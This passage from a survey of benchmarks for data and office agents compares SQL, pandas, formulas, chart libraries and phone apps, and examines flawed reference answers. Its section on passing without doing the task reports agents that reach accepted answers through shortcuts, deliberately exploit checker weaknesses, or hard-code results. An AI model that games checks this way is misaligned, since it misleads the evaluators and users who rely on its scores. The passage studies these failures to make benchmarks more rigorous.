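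The corrections can favour a particular system. After the *MCI-SQL* team corrected 412 questions, their own system's score on these rose from 44.66% to 65.78%, while the score of Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, another team's model, rose only from 41.99% to 43.93%. The errors may have penalised the *MCI-SQL* system more. Or the corrections may match that system's rules for interpreting questions, because the same people wrote those rules and decided what each question meant.

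### Answers that go out of date

A reference answer can also be right when its author writes it and wrong a year later. Spider 2.0-Snow uses public datasets in Snowflake, a commercial data warehouse, and their owners keep updating some of them. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* is a company's report on its own run of this benchmark. The company reviewed 32 cases where its results differed from the reference, and blamed the benchmark for 28 of them:

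| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The data had changed | 20 |
| Differences between database systems | 5 |
| The database was no longer available | 3 |
| A mistake in the query | 4 |

Some of the data had changed. In one case a count of users had risen from 465 to 467, and in another a house price index had changed from 6.55 to 6.8. Some datasets contain only recent records, so the rows behind the reference answer no longer exist. Three owners had withdrawn access to their data. The five differences between systems arose because many of the reference queries come from Google's BigQuery, which has functions that Snowflake lacks.

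Emergence AI has an interest in blaming the benchmark for its own failures, and nobody outside the company took part in this review. Still, the report lists all 32 cases with a reason for each, so others can check them. The explanation is plausible, because a count that differs by two users looks much more like a change in the data than a misunderstood question.

If a correct query could no longer match the reference in any of the 28 cases, the highest score possible with only correct queries would be 519 of 547, or 94.9%. The best score on the leaderboard in September 2026 was 96.7%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the datasets change at different times and the benchmark's makers at XLANG Lab have repaired the scoring program and refreshed the affected scores. But the gap suggests that some high scores partly come from matching the old published answers.

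Correcting the reference query would solve this problem only temporarily. The benchmark needs a frozen copy of the data, which BIRD provides as downloadable databases. Emergence AI instead removed 23 questions from its own version of Spider 2.0-Snow and corrected some of the reference queries.

### Disputed spreadsheet tasks

The closest thing to an audit for spreadsheets comes from GPT for Work, which sells an AI add-in for Excel. The company reviewed its own 30 failures on SpreadsheetBench Verified and called 19 of them "debatable".

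Some of its examples are convincing, including two unclear requests that a colleague could clear up with one question. One user wanted a percentage followed by the text "WIN RATE", and asked for both a whole number, such as 67%, and two decimal places. The agent wrote 67%, but the reference workbook has 66.67%. Another user wanted to delete the blank rows above a certain cell. The agent deleted only rows that were completely empty, but "blank" could also mean that the first column is empty.

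GPT for Work proposed 21 corrections: six for wrongly named files, six for errors in the evaluation and nine for debatable readings. The benchmark's makers accepted only four. The other 17 may still be right, since the makers also have an interest in the outcome, but the figure of 19 comes from one side of the dispute.

If all 19 answers had counted as correct, the company's score would have risen from 92.5% to 97.25%. That gain is larger than the 3-point gap between first and third place on the leaderboard. Other agents would probably have gained too, so the company can't conclude that it deserved first place.

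Both companies reviewed only the answers that the checker had marked wrong, so they could find right answers it had rejected but not wrong answers it had accepted. In the audit by Jin and colleagues, about one answer changed from right to wrong for every two that changed from wrong to right. A company that corrects only the errors that lowered its score will therefore overestimate its true score.

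### Passing without doing the task

An agent may also reach an accepted answer without using the ability being tested. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets out two conditions for a sound test of an agent. First, success at the task must require the ability that the benchmark tests, which is not the case if a shortcut leads to the right answer without the intended work. Second, the checker must record a success if and only if the agent has succeeded, which a faulty reference query prevents.

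*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such shortcuts in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks. It found them in 67.0% of the runs on one benchmark, Frontier Science, and in 66.7% of the tasks in another, AutoLab. Runs that used a shortcut scored between 0.45 and 1.00 higher than doing the task as intended, on a scale where full marks appear to be 1. Neither benchmark is about spreadsheets, databases or charts, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common shortcuts are in office tasks.

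An agent can get an unearned pass without intending to cheat. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes an unearned pass from a violation, which requires evidence that the agent deliberately exploited a weakness. A checker that looks only at the final result can't reliably tell an earned pass from an unearned one, so someone has to read the record of what the agent did. The paper also points out that a weakness may do no harm until agents become capable enough to find it. A benchmark that was sound when it was published can therefore become unsound without any change to its tasks.

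SpreadsheetBench's altered workbooks and MBABench's judge give some protection against shortcuts, but text-to-SQL benchmarks usually compare only the results. In its review, Emergence AI found one query that hard-coded values instead of calculating them, and its version of Spider 2.0-Snow checks for this more strictly.

### What it costs to make a task checkable

Many of these problems arise because an ordinary request can have several good answers. Benchmark makers have found ways to score the answers with a program, but each makes the task less like the work it represents.

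The most direct way to fix an ambiguous request is to write it so precisely that only one answer fits. *SpreadsheetBench 2* did this for whole workbooks, and Jin and colleagues did it for the question about the French Grand Prix. Such requests are fairer to the model and often easier for it, but few people write this precisely. Emergence AI counted 10 to 12 choices left open in an average Spider 2.0-Snow question. One question asks how many days passed between each visitor's first visit to a website and their first purchase. It leaves 11 choices open, including the time zone and what counts as a visit. Someone who settled all 11 in advance would have done much of the analyst's thinking, and the benchmark would no longer test whether the model can do it.

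Hints like those in BIRD keep the question short, but they have to be correct, and they mean the model doesn't have to find the facts itself. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues went further by letting the model under test ask about anything unclear. A second model, which could see the reference answer, replied with a hint. This is a good way to find out whether a model fails because it lacks information or because it can't write the code. But in an office, a colleague answering such questions wouldn't already have the finished answer. If the reference is wrong, the hint also leads the model towards the wrong answer and raises its score.

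Testing with simulated users is closer to real work because the model has to notice what information is missing and ask for it. BIRD-SQL calls ambiguity an inherent feature of natural language, and its makers plan to add a setting with such conversations to their leaderboard. This would let them keep vague questions without accepting every interpretation as correct. However, a simulated user always has a definite answer, which a real one may not.

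Rubrics allow for several good answers, but their scores depend on subjective weights and on a model judge that is sometimes wrong. None of the audits in this section covers a rubric, so it is unknown whether rubrics contain as many mistakes as reference queries.

The choice between these methods depends on what the score is for. A developer checking whether last week's change improved an agent needs a test that gives the same result every time, and can accept precisely worded requests and frozen data. An office deciding whether it can hand its monthly report to an agent needs a test with vague requests and untidy files, and will have to pay people to read at least some of the results.

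## The same question answered in SQL, Python and spreadsheet formulas

BIRD and SpreadsheetBench use different software, but they also differ in their questions, data and checkers, and in the mistakes in their reference answers. To isolate the software's effect on scores, several teams have kept the question and data the same and changed only the language of the answer. If a model finds the region with the highest March sales in SQL but not in pandas, it probably understood the question and had trouble with pandas.

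Most models do better in SQL than in Python on BIRD's questions, but they do much better in Python on two other collections of questions.

### SQL answers rewritten in pandas

BIRD-Python, the comparison by Hu and colleagues, needed a pandas reference answer for each of BIRD's 1,534 development questions. The team exported the databases to plain data files, had three language models rewrite each reference query in pandas, and kept the programs whose results matched those of the query. People had to correct the program in 370 cases.

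Many of the corrections concerned a database's default behavior. One question asks for certain schools in Riverside and their funding type, which is missing for some schools. SQL's GROUP BY puts rows with a missing value into their own group. The pandas equivalent drops them by default, so a model's pandas answer left out schools that belonged in the result. Another question asks for the five cities with the lowest enrolment. If several cities tie for fifth place, SQL and pandas may return different ones, and the reference answer uses SQL's result.

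The model that judged the results in both languages ignored row order unless the question asked for sorting, treated 0.227 and 22.7% as equal, and accepted extra descriptive columns. Three experts reviewed 600 verdicts. Hu and colleagues describe the judge as consistent with the experts but give no rate of agreement.

These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the models. The number after a name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

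| Model | SQL | Python | SQL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 52.93 | 35.95 | 16.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 58.74 | 54.30 | 4.44 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 59.45 | 56.58 | 2.87 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 61.60 | 45.83 | 15.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.32 | 62.52 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3-Max | 63.10 | 63.43 | −0.33 |

Within the Qwen2.5-Coder family, larger models lose less when they switch to Python, and the largest models in the test lose nothing. But size isn't the only factor, because Qwen3-Coder 30B loses almost as much as a model a quarter of its size.

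The set-up may have lowered Python's scores. The instructions for Python prohibited defining functions, while those for SQL only required a query. The Python program also had to load the files itself and run without an error on the first attempt.

Some of the Python answers counted as failures may be correct. One question was which active district has the highest average reading score. The table has rows for single schools as well as for districts. The model's pandas program kept only the district rows and found a top score of 638, while the reference query considered every row and picked a school with 642. Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to the restriction the model added, but the question is about districts, so the model's interpretation seems better than the reference.

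### Hints taken from the reference answer

Hu and colleagues believe Python's lower scores come mainly from missing information about what the user wants. To test this, they let each model ask questions, and Qwen3-Max replied with the hints described earlier, which it took from the reference answers.

| Model | SQL | Python | SQL with hints | Python with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 7B | 61.22 | 53.19 | 71.38 | 71.19 |
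| Qwen3 32B | 61.80 | 60.10 | 72.75 | 72.49 |
| Qwen3-Max | 63.10 | 63.43 | 80.05 | 73.21 |

The hints closed an 8-point gap for the smallest model and a gap of less than 2 points for the middle one. For Qwen3-Max, they turned a tie into a 7-point lead for SQL. The conclusion that Python matches SQL once the information is complete therefore holds for two of the three models.

Qwen3-Max had instructions to name the specific columns and values needed in its hints, but not to reveal any code. In one case, a model asked what counts as a "continuation school" and how to handle division by zero. The reply gave the column and value that identify these schools and specified which rows to leave out.

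Some of the information in the hints is business knowledge that a colleague might supply. The rest is what the model would normally have to work out itself, such as which of several suitable-looking columns to use. With both provided, the remaining task is close to translating instructions into code, and the equal scores show that the two smaller models can do this about as well in pandas as in SQL. They don't show that missing business knowledge caused the original gap, because the hints also made the data easier to find. A better test would use hints from someone who knows the business but hasn't seen the query.

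### Precise wording and the lead of SQL

*BIRD-Persona* (Hill, Chorasiya and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording of the questions directly. GPT-5.2 received each BIRD question with its reference query and wrote two versions, one in everyday language and one in technical language. The everyday version of one question is "What are the last names of the drivers from Italy?" The technical version is an instruction to list the surname column of the drivers table for rows where nationality equals "Italian", which is almost an SQL query in English. Everyday versions average 14 words and technical ones 58.

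Nine models answered 1,516 questions in all three wordings and both languages, with three descriptions of the database, for a total of 245,592 answers. The judge followed the same rules as in BIRD-Python.

| Wording | SQL | pandas | SQL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 56.1% | 49.4% | 6.7 |
| Original | 63.4% | 55.3% | 8.1 |
| Technical | 88.9% | 76.6% | 12.3 |

More information widened the gap between SQL and pandas here, whereas it closed the gap for the smaller models in BIRD-Python. GLM-4 32B got 47.6% right in both languages with everyday wording, but 85.5% in SQL and 75.7% in pandas with technical wording. The likely reason is that the technical versions follow the structure of SQL. Each named table, column and condition corresponds to part of a query, but a pandas program also has to carry the data correctly from step to step.

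Clearer requests explain only part of the rise to 88.9%. GPT-5.2 wrote the technical versions from the reference queries, so when a query contains a mistake, the new question may describe that mistake, and a model that follows the question is marked correct. Judging by the other audits of BIRD, the corrections in BIRD-Python probably missed many of these mistakes.

But the everyday versions were rarely impossible to answer. Reviewers who could see the reference query found that only 8 of 150 randomly chosen ones left out a requirement that nobody could have inferred. An office worker's request probably resembles these more than the technical versions. These models got about half of the everyday versions wrong whether they wrote SQL or pandas, which matters more for such requests than the choice between the two.

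Averaged over all wordings, SQL led for eight of the nine models. The lead ranged from 3 points for GLM-4 32B to 21 for Qwen3-Coder 30B. Strong models had a gap too. GPT-5.1 got 72.1% in SQL and 63.4% in pandas, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 76.5% and 71.4%.

The exception was Google's Gemma 4 26B, which got 62.3% in SQL and 66.6% in pandas. Its lead in pandas depended on how the prompt described the database. With only the table definitions, Gemma did slightly better in SQL, at 66.6% against 64.9%. Longer descriptions, with example values and statistics for each column, raised its pandas score a little and lowered its SQL score to about 60%. Many of its queries had faulty syntax or referred to columns that don't exist, and 16.4% failed to run.

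For some of the other models, crashes were more common in pandas. Qwen3-Coder 30B's pandas programs stopped with an error 20.5% of the time, compared with 5.4% for its SQL queries. The extra crashes could account for at most 15 points of the model's 21-point gap between the languages. For GPT-5.1, they could account for at most 2 of 9 points. An agent that sees an error message can try again, so much of the gap for a model like Qwen3-Coder 30B might disappear in a scaffold that allows retries. When GPT-5.1's pandas programs failed, they mostly ran but returned the wrong result, which is harder for an agent to notice.

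### Separating the language from the question

With 245,592 answers, even a tiny difference would look certain if every answer counted as separate evidence. But each question appears 162 times, and a very hard question produces wrong answers nearly every time. Hill and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, a statistical method for repeated measurements of the same items. They fitted it separately for each language model. In words, it looks like this:

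```
log-odds of a correct answer =
    a starting level
  + the effect of pandas
  + the effects of precise wording, complexity and database description
  + how much each of these changes the effect of pandas
  + this question's own difficulty
  + this question's own additional effect of pandas
  + this database's own difficulty
```

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The method is "mixed" because some effects are the same for all questions, while others vary by question or database. If a question is hard in every language and wording, the method counts that difficulty as an effect of the question, not of pandas.

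Using pandas instead of SQL lowered the log-odds of a correct answer for the same eight models, by between 0.65 (GLM-4 32B) and 2.25 (Qwen3-Coder 30B). The effect for Gemma was practically zero. These figures are for a question of average wording and complexity, when the model is given only the table definitions. A drop of 0.65 roughly halves the odds. If GLM-4 32B had an 80% chance of answering such a question correctly in SQL, it would have a 68% chance in pandas. With the same 80% chance in SQL, Qwen3-Coder 30B would have a 30% chance in pandas.

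The effect of using pandas varies widely between questions. For GPT-5.1, it averages −1.51, with a standard deviation of 1.75. If the effects follow a bell curve, as the method assumes, pandas is the easier language for about a fifth of the questions.

The form of the reference query explains some of the variation. Nested queries were hard for every model, but they hurt performance less in pandas than in SQL. To find which regions had above-average sales in March, for example, a SQL query has to contain another query that calculates the average, while a pandas program can calculate the average on one line and use it on the next. But for eight of the nine models, SQL's lead tended to grow with the number of columns involved. Hill and colleagues suggest this is because a pandas program has to name and keep track of the columns at every step.

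### Questions on which SQL does worst

*Fortune* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared spreadsheet formulas, Python and SQL as ways for a model to answer questions about tables. The model wrote a formula, program or query, which a program then ran to get the answer. The comparison used four sets of questions about flat tables, which have one row of headings and one record per row. WikiTQ and TabFact use tables from Wikipedia, FinQA uses tables from financial reports, and TableBench has harder questions from several fields.

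Cao and colleagues tested a 7B model before and after reinforcement learning, with a separate training run for each language. They gave a small part of the reward for programs that ran but returned a wrong answer, because small models need to learn to write valid formulas before they can get answers right.

| Questions | SQL | Python | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sets, before training | 11.84% | 35.64% | 37.99% |
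| All four sets, after training | 55.60% | 64.00% | 64.23% |
| WikiTQ, after training | 67.58% | 70.46% | 70.67% |
| TabFact, after training | 83.94% | 84.42% | 84.50% |
| FinQA, after training | 38.79% | 65.85% | 65.89% |
| TableBench, after training | 32.09% | 35.26% | 35.84% |

After training, Python and formulas score about the same. Their 0.23-point difference is far too small to mean anything, especially with only one training run per language. SQL is still 8 points behind Python, but most of that gap comes from FinQA. On the other three sets, SQL averages 61.2% and Python 63.4%.

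FinQA's questions often require a calculation with a few specific cells, and some of the numbers may be in the text around the table. If revenue for two years is in B5 and C5, the formula `=(C5-B5)/B5` gives the growth rate. SQL can subtract and divide just as well, but it has no cell addresses, so the query must find the row by its label and the years by their column names. A small difference in spelling makes it fail. Such mismatches are a more likely reason for the low score than the limited ability to handle numerical computation that Cao and colleagues attribute to SQL.

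The researchers also tested Python and formulas, without training, on tables with nested headings or several tables on one sheet. Formulas scored 33.6% on average and Python 27.4%. Formulas led by only 2 points on the flat tables, so the 6-point lead here fits the idea that they work better on irregular layouts.

However, a formula can return the right answer without calculating anything. The tables are small (those in WikiTQ average 19 rows), and the model is given every cell with its address. For the March question, it could read the four rows, find that North sold most and write `=A2`. In one set of questions about airlines, the trained model's formulas averaged fewer than six characters, so many of them probably just pointed to a cell. High scores for formulas therefore partly reflect how well the model reads a table. In BIRD, where a table can have hundreds of thousands of rows, the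 model can't find the answer by reading.

SQL also did badly on DataGovBench, which Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026) describe in *Data Analysis in the Wild*. The data come from government websites, mainly in Canada and the United States. The tables average 210,000 rows, and more than a third of the datasets have several tables. The paper compares Python and SQL on the 145 questions with a text answer, leaving out those that require a chart. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 54.5% correctly in Python and 24.1% in SQL. GPT-4o, an older model, answered 30.3% correctly in Python and 14.5% in SQL. The SQL queries contained syntax errors or used the wrong columns more often than the Python code did.

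### Why the results disagree

Two of the models appear in comparisons with opposite results. The Fortune paper doesn't name the model in its three-language test, but its formula scores match those reported elsewhere in the paper for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which Hu and colleagues also tested.

| Model | Questions | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | BIRD-Python | 52.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Fortune's flat tables | 11.8% | 35.6% |
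| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BIRD-Persona | 74.1% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DataGovBench | 24.1% | 54.5% |

Differences between models can't explain these reversals, so the cause must be in the questions, the data or the scoring. Model size may affect how large SQL's lead is on BIRD, but Hill and colleagues draw no conclusion about this because their models also differ in training and design.

The difference between SQL and Python may well come from how the questions were made. Every BIRD question has an SQL query as its reference answer, so SQL can express the answer. Where the two languages treat missing values or ties differently, SQL's result counts as correct. DataGovBench was built using Python. Hasegawa and colleagues kept only datasets with a file that pandas could read, had four language models write Python answers, and had people correct the code. However, they also removed candidate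 questions on which all four models' answers agreed, which worked against Python because these were probably the easiest to answer in it. WikiTQ and TabFact, which don't come from either language, show almost no difference after training. This is consistent with the explanation, although training may also have removed an earlier difference.

The form of the data is another likely cause. BIRD's databases come with declared data types and links between tables, and Hu and colleagues gave these to the models for both SQL and Python. Files from government websites may have numbers stored as text, such as "1,234,567", or dates with the day before the month. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had trouble with such data in Python, where failed conversions made up 23.2% of its errors on the whole benchmark. But a Python program can clean the data in separate steps before calculating, while a SQL query has to include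 the cleaning in the query itself.

The benchmarks also differ in scoring, since BIRD-Python's judge ignores harmless differences in form and DataGovBench requires an exact match. DataGovBench's questions also specify the form of the answer, such as a list of tuples, which is a Python format. An SQL query returns a table, so a program has to convert the result before comparing it, and any fault in the conversion would lower only the SQL score. Strict scoring is unlikely to explain the whole 30-point gap, since answers with syntax errors or wrong columns would fail under any judge. Nobody has scored the same set of answers with both methods, so the effect is unknown.

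The gap between SQL and Python varies between studies, even on the same questions with the same judging rules. For Qwen3-Coder 30B, Hu and colleagues found 61.6% in SQL and 45.8% in Python. With BIRD's original wording, Hill and colleagues found 62.0% and 41.6%. The SQL scores are almost equal, but SQL's lead is about 16 points in the first study and 20 in the second. The studies used different prompts and settings, so a difference of a few points between languages may depend on those choices.

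The origin of the questions and the form of the data probably explain most of the disagreement. These studies can't separate their effects, because DataGovBench differs from BIRD in both. To separate them, one could load DataGovBench's files into a properly typed database, write SQL reference answers and rerun the comparison. If SQL then matched Python, the original gap would be due to the untidy files and the Python-based answers rather than the questions.

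### What a gap says about transfer

Only tests before and after training can show whether a model's ability in one language came from training in another. A model might learn from SQL examples how to filter and group data and apply this in pandas, but still score lower there because its code doesn't account for pandas dropping rows with missing values. Equal scores may simply mean that the developer trained the model thoroughly in both languages.

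A gap between languages also doesn't show that one of them can't express the answer. The FlexSQL agent of Pham and colleagues can write either SQL or Python for each attempt, then takes a vote on the results. With a 120B model, it solved 87 of 135 Spider 2.0 questions about ordinary databases. The winning answers came only from Python in 24 of these, only from SQL in 22, and from both in 41. Without Python, the agent solved only 71.

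Yet SQL could express nearly all of the answers the agent had found only in Python. Across several experiments, Pham and colleagues had a model translate 93 of these Python programs into SQL, and 90 of the translations returned the same result. The agent often failed to find the query directly but could write it once it had a working program to follow. This suggests that an agent with access to both languages can avoid part of the gap, but the comparison wasn't controlled, because the agent chose the language for each attempt and may never have tried SQL on some questions.

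The results are less informative about spreadsheets. Only Fortune, by Cao and colleagues, tested formulas, and its formulas return a single answer to a question about a small table. A person working in Excel may need to write 60 formulas that refer to one another, put them in the right cells, and avoid damaging the rest of the workbook. None of these studies tested models on editing a whole workbook, so a model that does equally well with formulas and Python in Fortune could still be much worse at the tasks in SpreadsheetBench.

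## The same chart or task moved to a different program

A model can also be given a familiar task in an unfamiliar program. An office might switch from Excel to LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program, or want its Python charts redrawn for a website. The request and the data stay the same, but the commands, menus and defaults change.

### Five charting libraries

In DV-World's 80 adaptation tasks, an agent updates an existing chart using Python, Apache ECharts, Vega-Lite, D3.js or Plotly.js. In Python, agents mostly use Matplotlib and Seaborn. ECharts and Vega-Lite draw a chart from a description of it. D3.js gives the programmer control over every line, shape and label, and Plotly.js makes interactive charts for web pages.

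Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the test, scored 60.36 in Python, 56.34 in D3.js, 49.76 in Plotly.js, 46.30 in Vega-Lite and 44.45 in ECharts. Meng and colleagues write that the top models did better in Python and Vega-Lite than in D3.js and Plotly.js, but Gemini 3 Pro did worse in Vega-Lite than in either of those two. All nine models together averaged 46 in Python and between 35 and 39 in each of the other four. The best of those four varied from model to model.

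As with DV-World's new charts, half of each score comes from the data match and half from the model judge's mark for the picture. The two halves differ greatly, so each cell below lists them separately, with the data match first.

| Library | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4.1 | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 68.3 / 52.4 | 68.7 / 42.9 | 33.9 / 41.2 | 49.8 / 42.1 |
| ECharts | 61.7 / 27.2 | 58.1 / 21.6 | 70.2 / 17.8 | 50.5 / 19.5 |
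| Vega-Lite | 65.7 / 26.9 | 59.6 / 25.0 | 70.9 / 21.5 | 51.5 / 23.0 |
| D3.js | 72.7 / 40.0 | 61.5 / 15.5 | 71.7 / 20.1 | 54.9 / 22.0 |
| Plotly.js | 70.0 / 29.5 | 61.0 / 16.5 | 74.1 / 25.4 | 55.0 / 19.0 |

All nine models got their best picture score in Python, and the average score in the other libraries was about half the Python average. The average data match hardly changed. Gemini 3 Pro's picture scores fell similarly in a second scaffold, OpenHands, from 49.9 in Python to between 22 and 34 in the other libraries, so the drop isn't specific to DV-World's own scaffold.

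GPT-4.1 is the main exception on data. It matched only a third of the table in Python, but at least 70% in every other library. In both scaffolds, Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse on data in Python than in ECharts, D3.js and Plotly.js. One possible reason is that a Python program can draw a chart from data it already holds in memory, so a model may be less accurate when writing the separate table that the checker reads.

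### Why the data scores stayed level

These results suggest that models draw well only in Python, but the data scores are weak evidence that models can choose the right data for any library. Under DV-World's instructions, the agent must save the final table as a file before it draws anything, whichever library it has to use, and it can run Python in every task. If the March sales by region had to appear in a D3.js chart, the agent could calculate them with the same pandas code as for a Python chart. The data scores were probably the same across libraries because the data work never had to move to a different tool.

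This result is still useful because an agent can prepare the data in the language it handles best and switch only for the drawing. But it doesn't show that a model able to filter and group data in pandas can do the same in D3.js.

The fall in the picture marks is harder to explain away, though its size is uncertain. Six of the 16 points on which the judge compares the chart with the reference picture concern style, such as gridlines. In one published example, the agent gets a target picture and a Python script and has to reproduce the picture in ECharts. If many of the reference pictures were made in Python, an agent working in Python would get some of the style points from Python's default settings, while an agent working in ECharts would have to imitate those defaults.

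The tasks may also differ between libraries. Some appear in more than one, such as a task in Python, ECharts and D3.js that asks for a ridgeline chart, which stacks several curves above one another, to compare life expectancy in four groups of countries. But it is unclear how many of the 80 tasks appear in all five libraries. The overall score is the plain average of the five library scores, which would be true if each library had 16 tasks, but also if the groups were unequal and Meng and colleagues weighted them equally.

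People scored between 82 and 88 in every library, which suggests the tasks were about equally hard. However, they completed only ten adaptation tasks, about two per library.

The ridgeline task was also marked inconsistently. Gemini 3 Pro got 6 of the 16 points in Python and 3 in ECharts, where it lost a point for the overall trend. According to the published explanations, the curves in both charts successfully mirror those in the reference, yet only the Python chart got that point.

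Meng and colleagues found that scores fall as the target code gets longer, and they suggest that wordy libraries such as D3.js are harder for the model. Code length can't be the main reason for the gap between Python and the rest, because Gemini 3 Pro's picture score was much lower in Vega-Lite than in D3.js, even though Vega-Lite descriptions are usually short.

Letting the agent look at the chart seems to help in D3.js. Without the image-viewing tool, Gemini 3 Pro scored 7.7 points lower in D3.js, 2.3 lower in Python and almost the same in Vega-Lite. This makes sense because a D3.js program has to position many elements itself, and mistakes such as overlapping labels are easier to see in a picture than in code.

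Models therefore probably draw charts better in Python than in the other libraries, but the true gap may be smaller than the one in the table.

### The same task in another phone app

The cleanest test of swapping programs is in *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026), which started from AndroidWorld, an existing benchmark in which agents operate Android apps by looking at the screen and tapping. AndroidWorld ties each task to one app, so a high score can mean that the agent understands the task or just that it knows that app.

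Tran and colleagues kept AndroidWorld's 11 apps and added 41 others, such as calendars, clocks and file managers, that do the same jobs. They wrote 100 tasks, 48 based on AndroidWorld's and 52 new, and paired each with the suitable apps, which gave 520 combinations. For the task of setting an alarm for 6 p.m., each clock app has its own checker, which reads the app's final state and checks whether an alarm is active for that time. The researchers kept a combination only if a person could complete it using only the six actions available to the agents, such as tapping, swiping and typing.

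Every agent did worse in the new apps than in the original ones. The eleven agents that worked from the instruction alone completed an average of 38.7% of the tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones. Including two more agents, which used one model to plan and another to find the place to tap, raised the averages to 43.6% and 31.4%.

The results also varied greatly across new apps, with a standard deviation of 20 to 37 points for most agents, so an agent's average is a poor predictor of its performance in any particular new app.

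| Agent | AndroidWorld's tasks, original apps | AndroidWorld's tasks, new apps | New tasks, original apps | New tasks, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 52.1% | 79.0% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4% | 41.8% | 66.6% | 47.8% |
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9% | 28.6% | 23.2% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7% | 17.7% | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| Average of 13 agents | 46.0% | 32.7% | 45.2% | 31.4% |

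The strongest agents often lost the most points, partly because they had more to lose. Qwen3-VL-8B started at 20.7%, so it couldn't have lost 29 points as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. On AndroidWorld's tasks, Gemini lost 36% of its successes, compared with 29% for the average agent. On the new tasks, it lost 25%, compared with an average of 31%. It also stayed well ahead of GPT-5.1 in the new apps. An agent's score in a familiar app is therefore a poor guide to how often it will succeed in an unfamiliar one, but scores can still help identify the better agent.

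### How much familiarity explains

Developers have used AndroidWorld to improve their agents, so some agents may have been trained on its tasks. UI Voyager-4B, a small model trained to operate screens, is the most likely example. In the original apps, it completed 53.9% of AndroidWorld's tasks but only 23.2% of the new tasks, and changing the task lowered its score more than changing the app did.

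The average agent scored 45.2% on new tasks in the original apps, about the same as its 46.0% on AndroidWorld's own tasks. Tran and colleagues conclude that the lower scores in the new apps come from the change of app and not from the way the tasks were written. That is a fair conclusion, but it doesn't explain why the new apps were harder. Agents may have practised in AndroidWorld's apps, and one that had learned where the buttons are in its calendar would still know that when given a new task there. Or the added apps may be more awkward to use, in which case an agent that had never seen any of the 52 apps would also do worse in the new ones.

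The human check shows that every task is possible, but not that the two groups of apps are equally easy to use. Timing people who had never used any of the apps would help settle this. The training data for most of the agents is unknown, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

Tran and colleagues also tested whether the agents lacked a plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a short list of steps for each task without seeing the app, and five agents received the list with the instruction. Their success rate rose from 37.8% to 40.9% in five of the ten categories and fell from 18.3% to 14.8% in the other five. In the categories where success rose, the steps seemed to help more in the original apps than in the new ones, though the difference could be due to chance. A list of this kind can include steps such as saving a contact and marking it as a favourite, but not where to find those buttons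 in a particular app.

The recorded failures are not enough to determine what the agents lacked. One model judge attributed most of them to planning, while another more often attributed them to the agent failing to find the right control or carry out the action. People labelled 559 of the failures with one of six causes, and the better judge's label matched theirs only 45% of the time.

When the program changes, performance may drop less for office agents than it did for these phone agents, because many office agents edit workbooks or query databases with code, without using menus. The phone results apply most directly to agents that work through a program's on-screen interface, as a person does.

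### Adapting agents with user manuals

A manual contains details that a general list of steps leaves out, such as which menu to open. In *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026) used manuals to help agents that operate desktop programs with mouse and keyboard.

The first is to write a plan before each task. A search program finds the sections of the manual closest in meaning to the request. A model with 27 billion parameters then reads these sections and a picture of the opening screen, and writes a plan that names buttons and keyboard shortcuts. The agent, a smaller model, keeps this plan until the end of the task.

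The second is reinforcement learning. GPT-5.4 turned sections of the manual into practice tasks, each with a plan. For LibreOffice Calc, there were 228 tasks from a manual with 536 sections. The agent tried them several times, and GPT-5.4 judged from the last five screenshots whether each attempt had succeeded. A failure earned nothing, and a success earned 1 point plus a small bonus for speed:

```
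reward = 1 + 0.1 × (longest − steps) / (longest − shortest)
```

"Longest" and "shortest" are the step counts of the longest and shortest attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent succeeds once in 10 steps and once in 30, and fails three times after 50. The faster success gets a reward of 1.10, the slower one gets 1.05, and each failure gets zero. No person has to demonstrate the task.

Yoon and colleagues tested two small agents, UI-TARS-1.5 and EvoCUA, on five programs from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop software. They also wrote 30 tasks for Slack, the workplace messaging program, which several common benchmarks leave out. These are the average success rates over five runs:

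| Program | UI-TARS-1.5 | UI-TARS-1.5 with manuals | EvoCUA | EvoCUA with manuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 14.5% | 34.0% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Impress (slides) | 38.2% | 45.4% | 36.0% | 45.3% |
| Writer (documents) | 40.9% | 44.4% | 46.1% | 50.4% |
| GIMP (images) | 53.9% | 60.8% | 80.0% | 81.5% |
| VSCode (programming) | 56.5% | 66.1% | 66.1% | 76.5% |
| Slack (messages) | 26.7% | 49.3% | 32.7% | 51.3% |

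Both agents improved in every program. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the gains in Slack were large because little of the agents' training data came from Slack. EvoCUA's results fit this explanation, since it started at almost the same level in Calc and Slack but gained 4 points in Calc and 19 in Slack. UI-TARS-1.5's results fit it less well, because it gained nearly as much in Calc as in Slack. A model also scored the Slack tasks, whereas OSWorld uses fixed rules.

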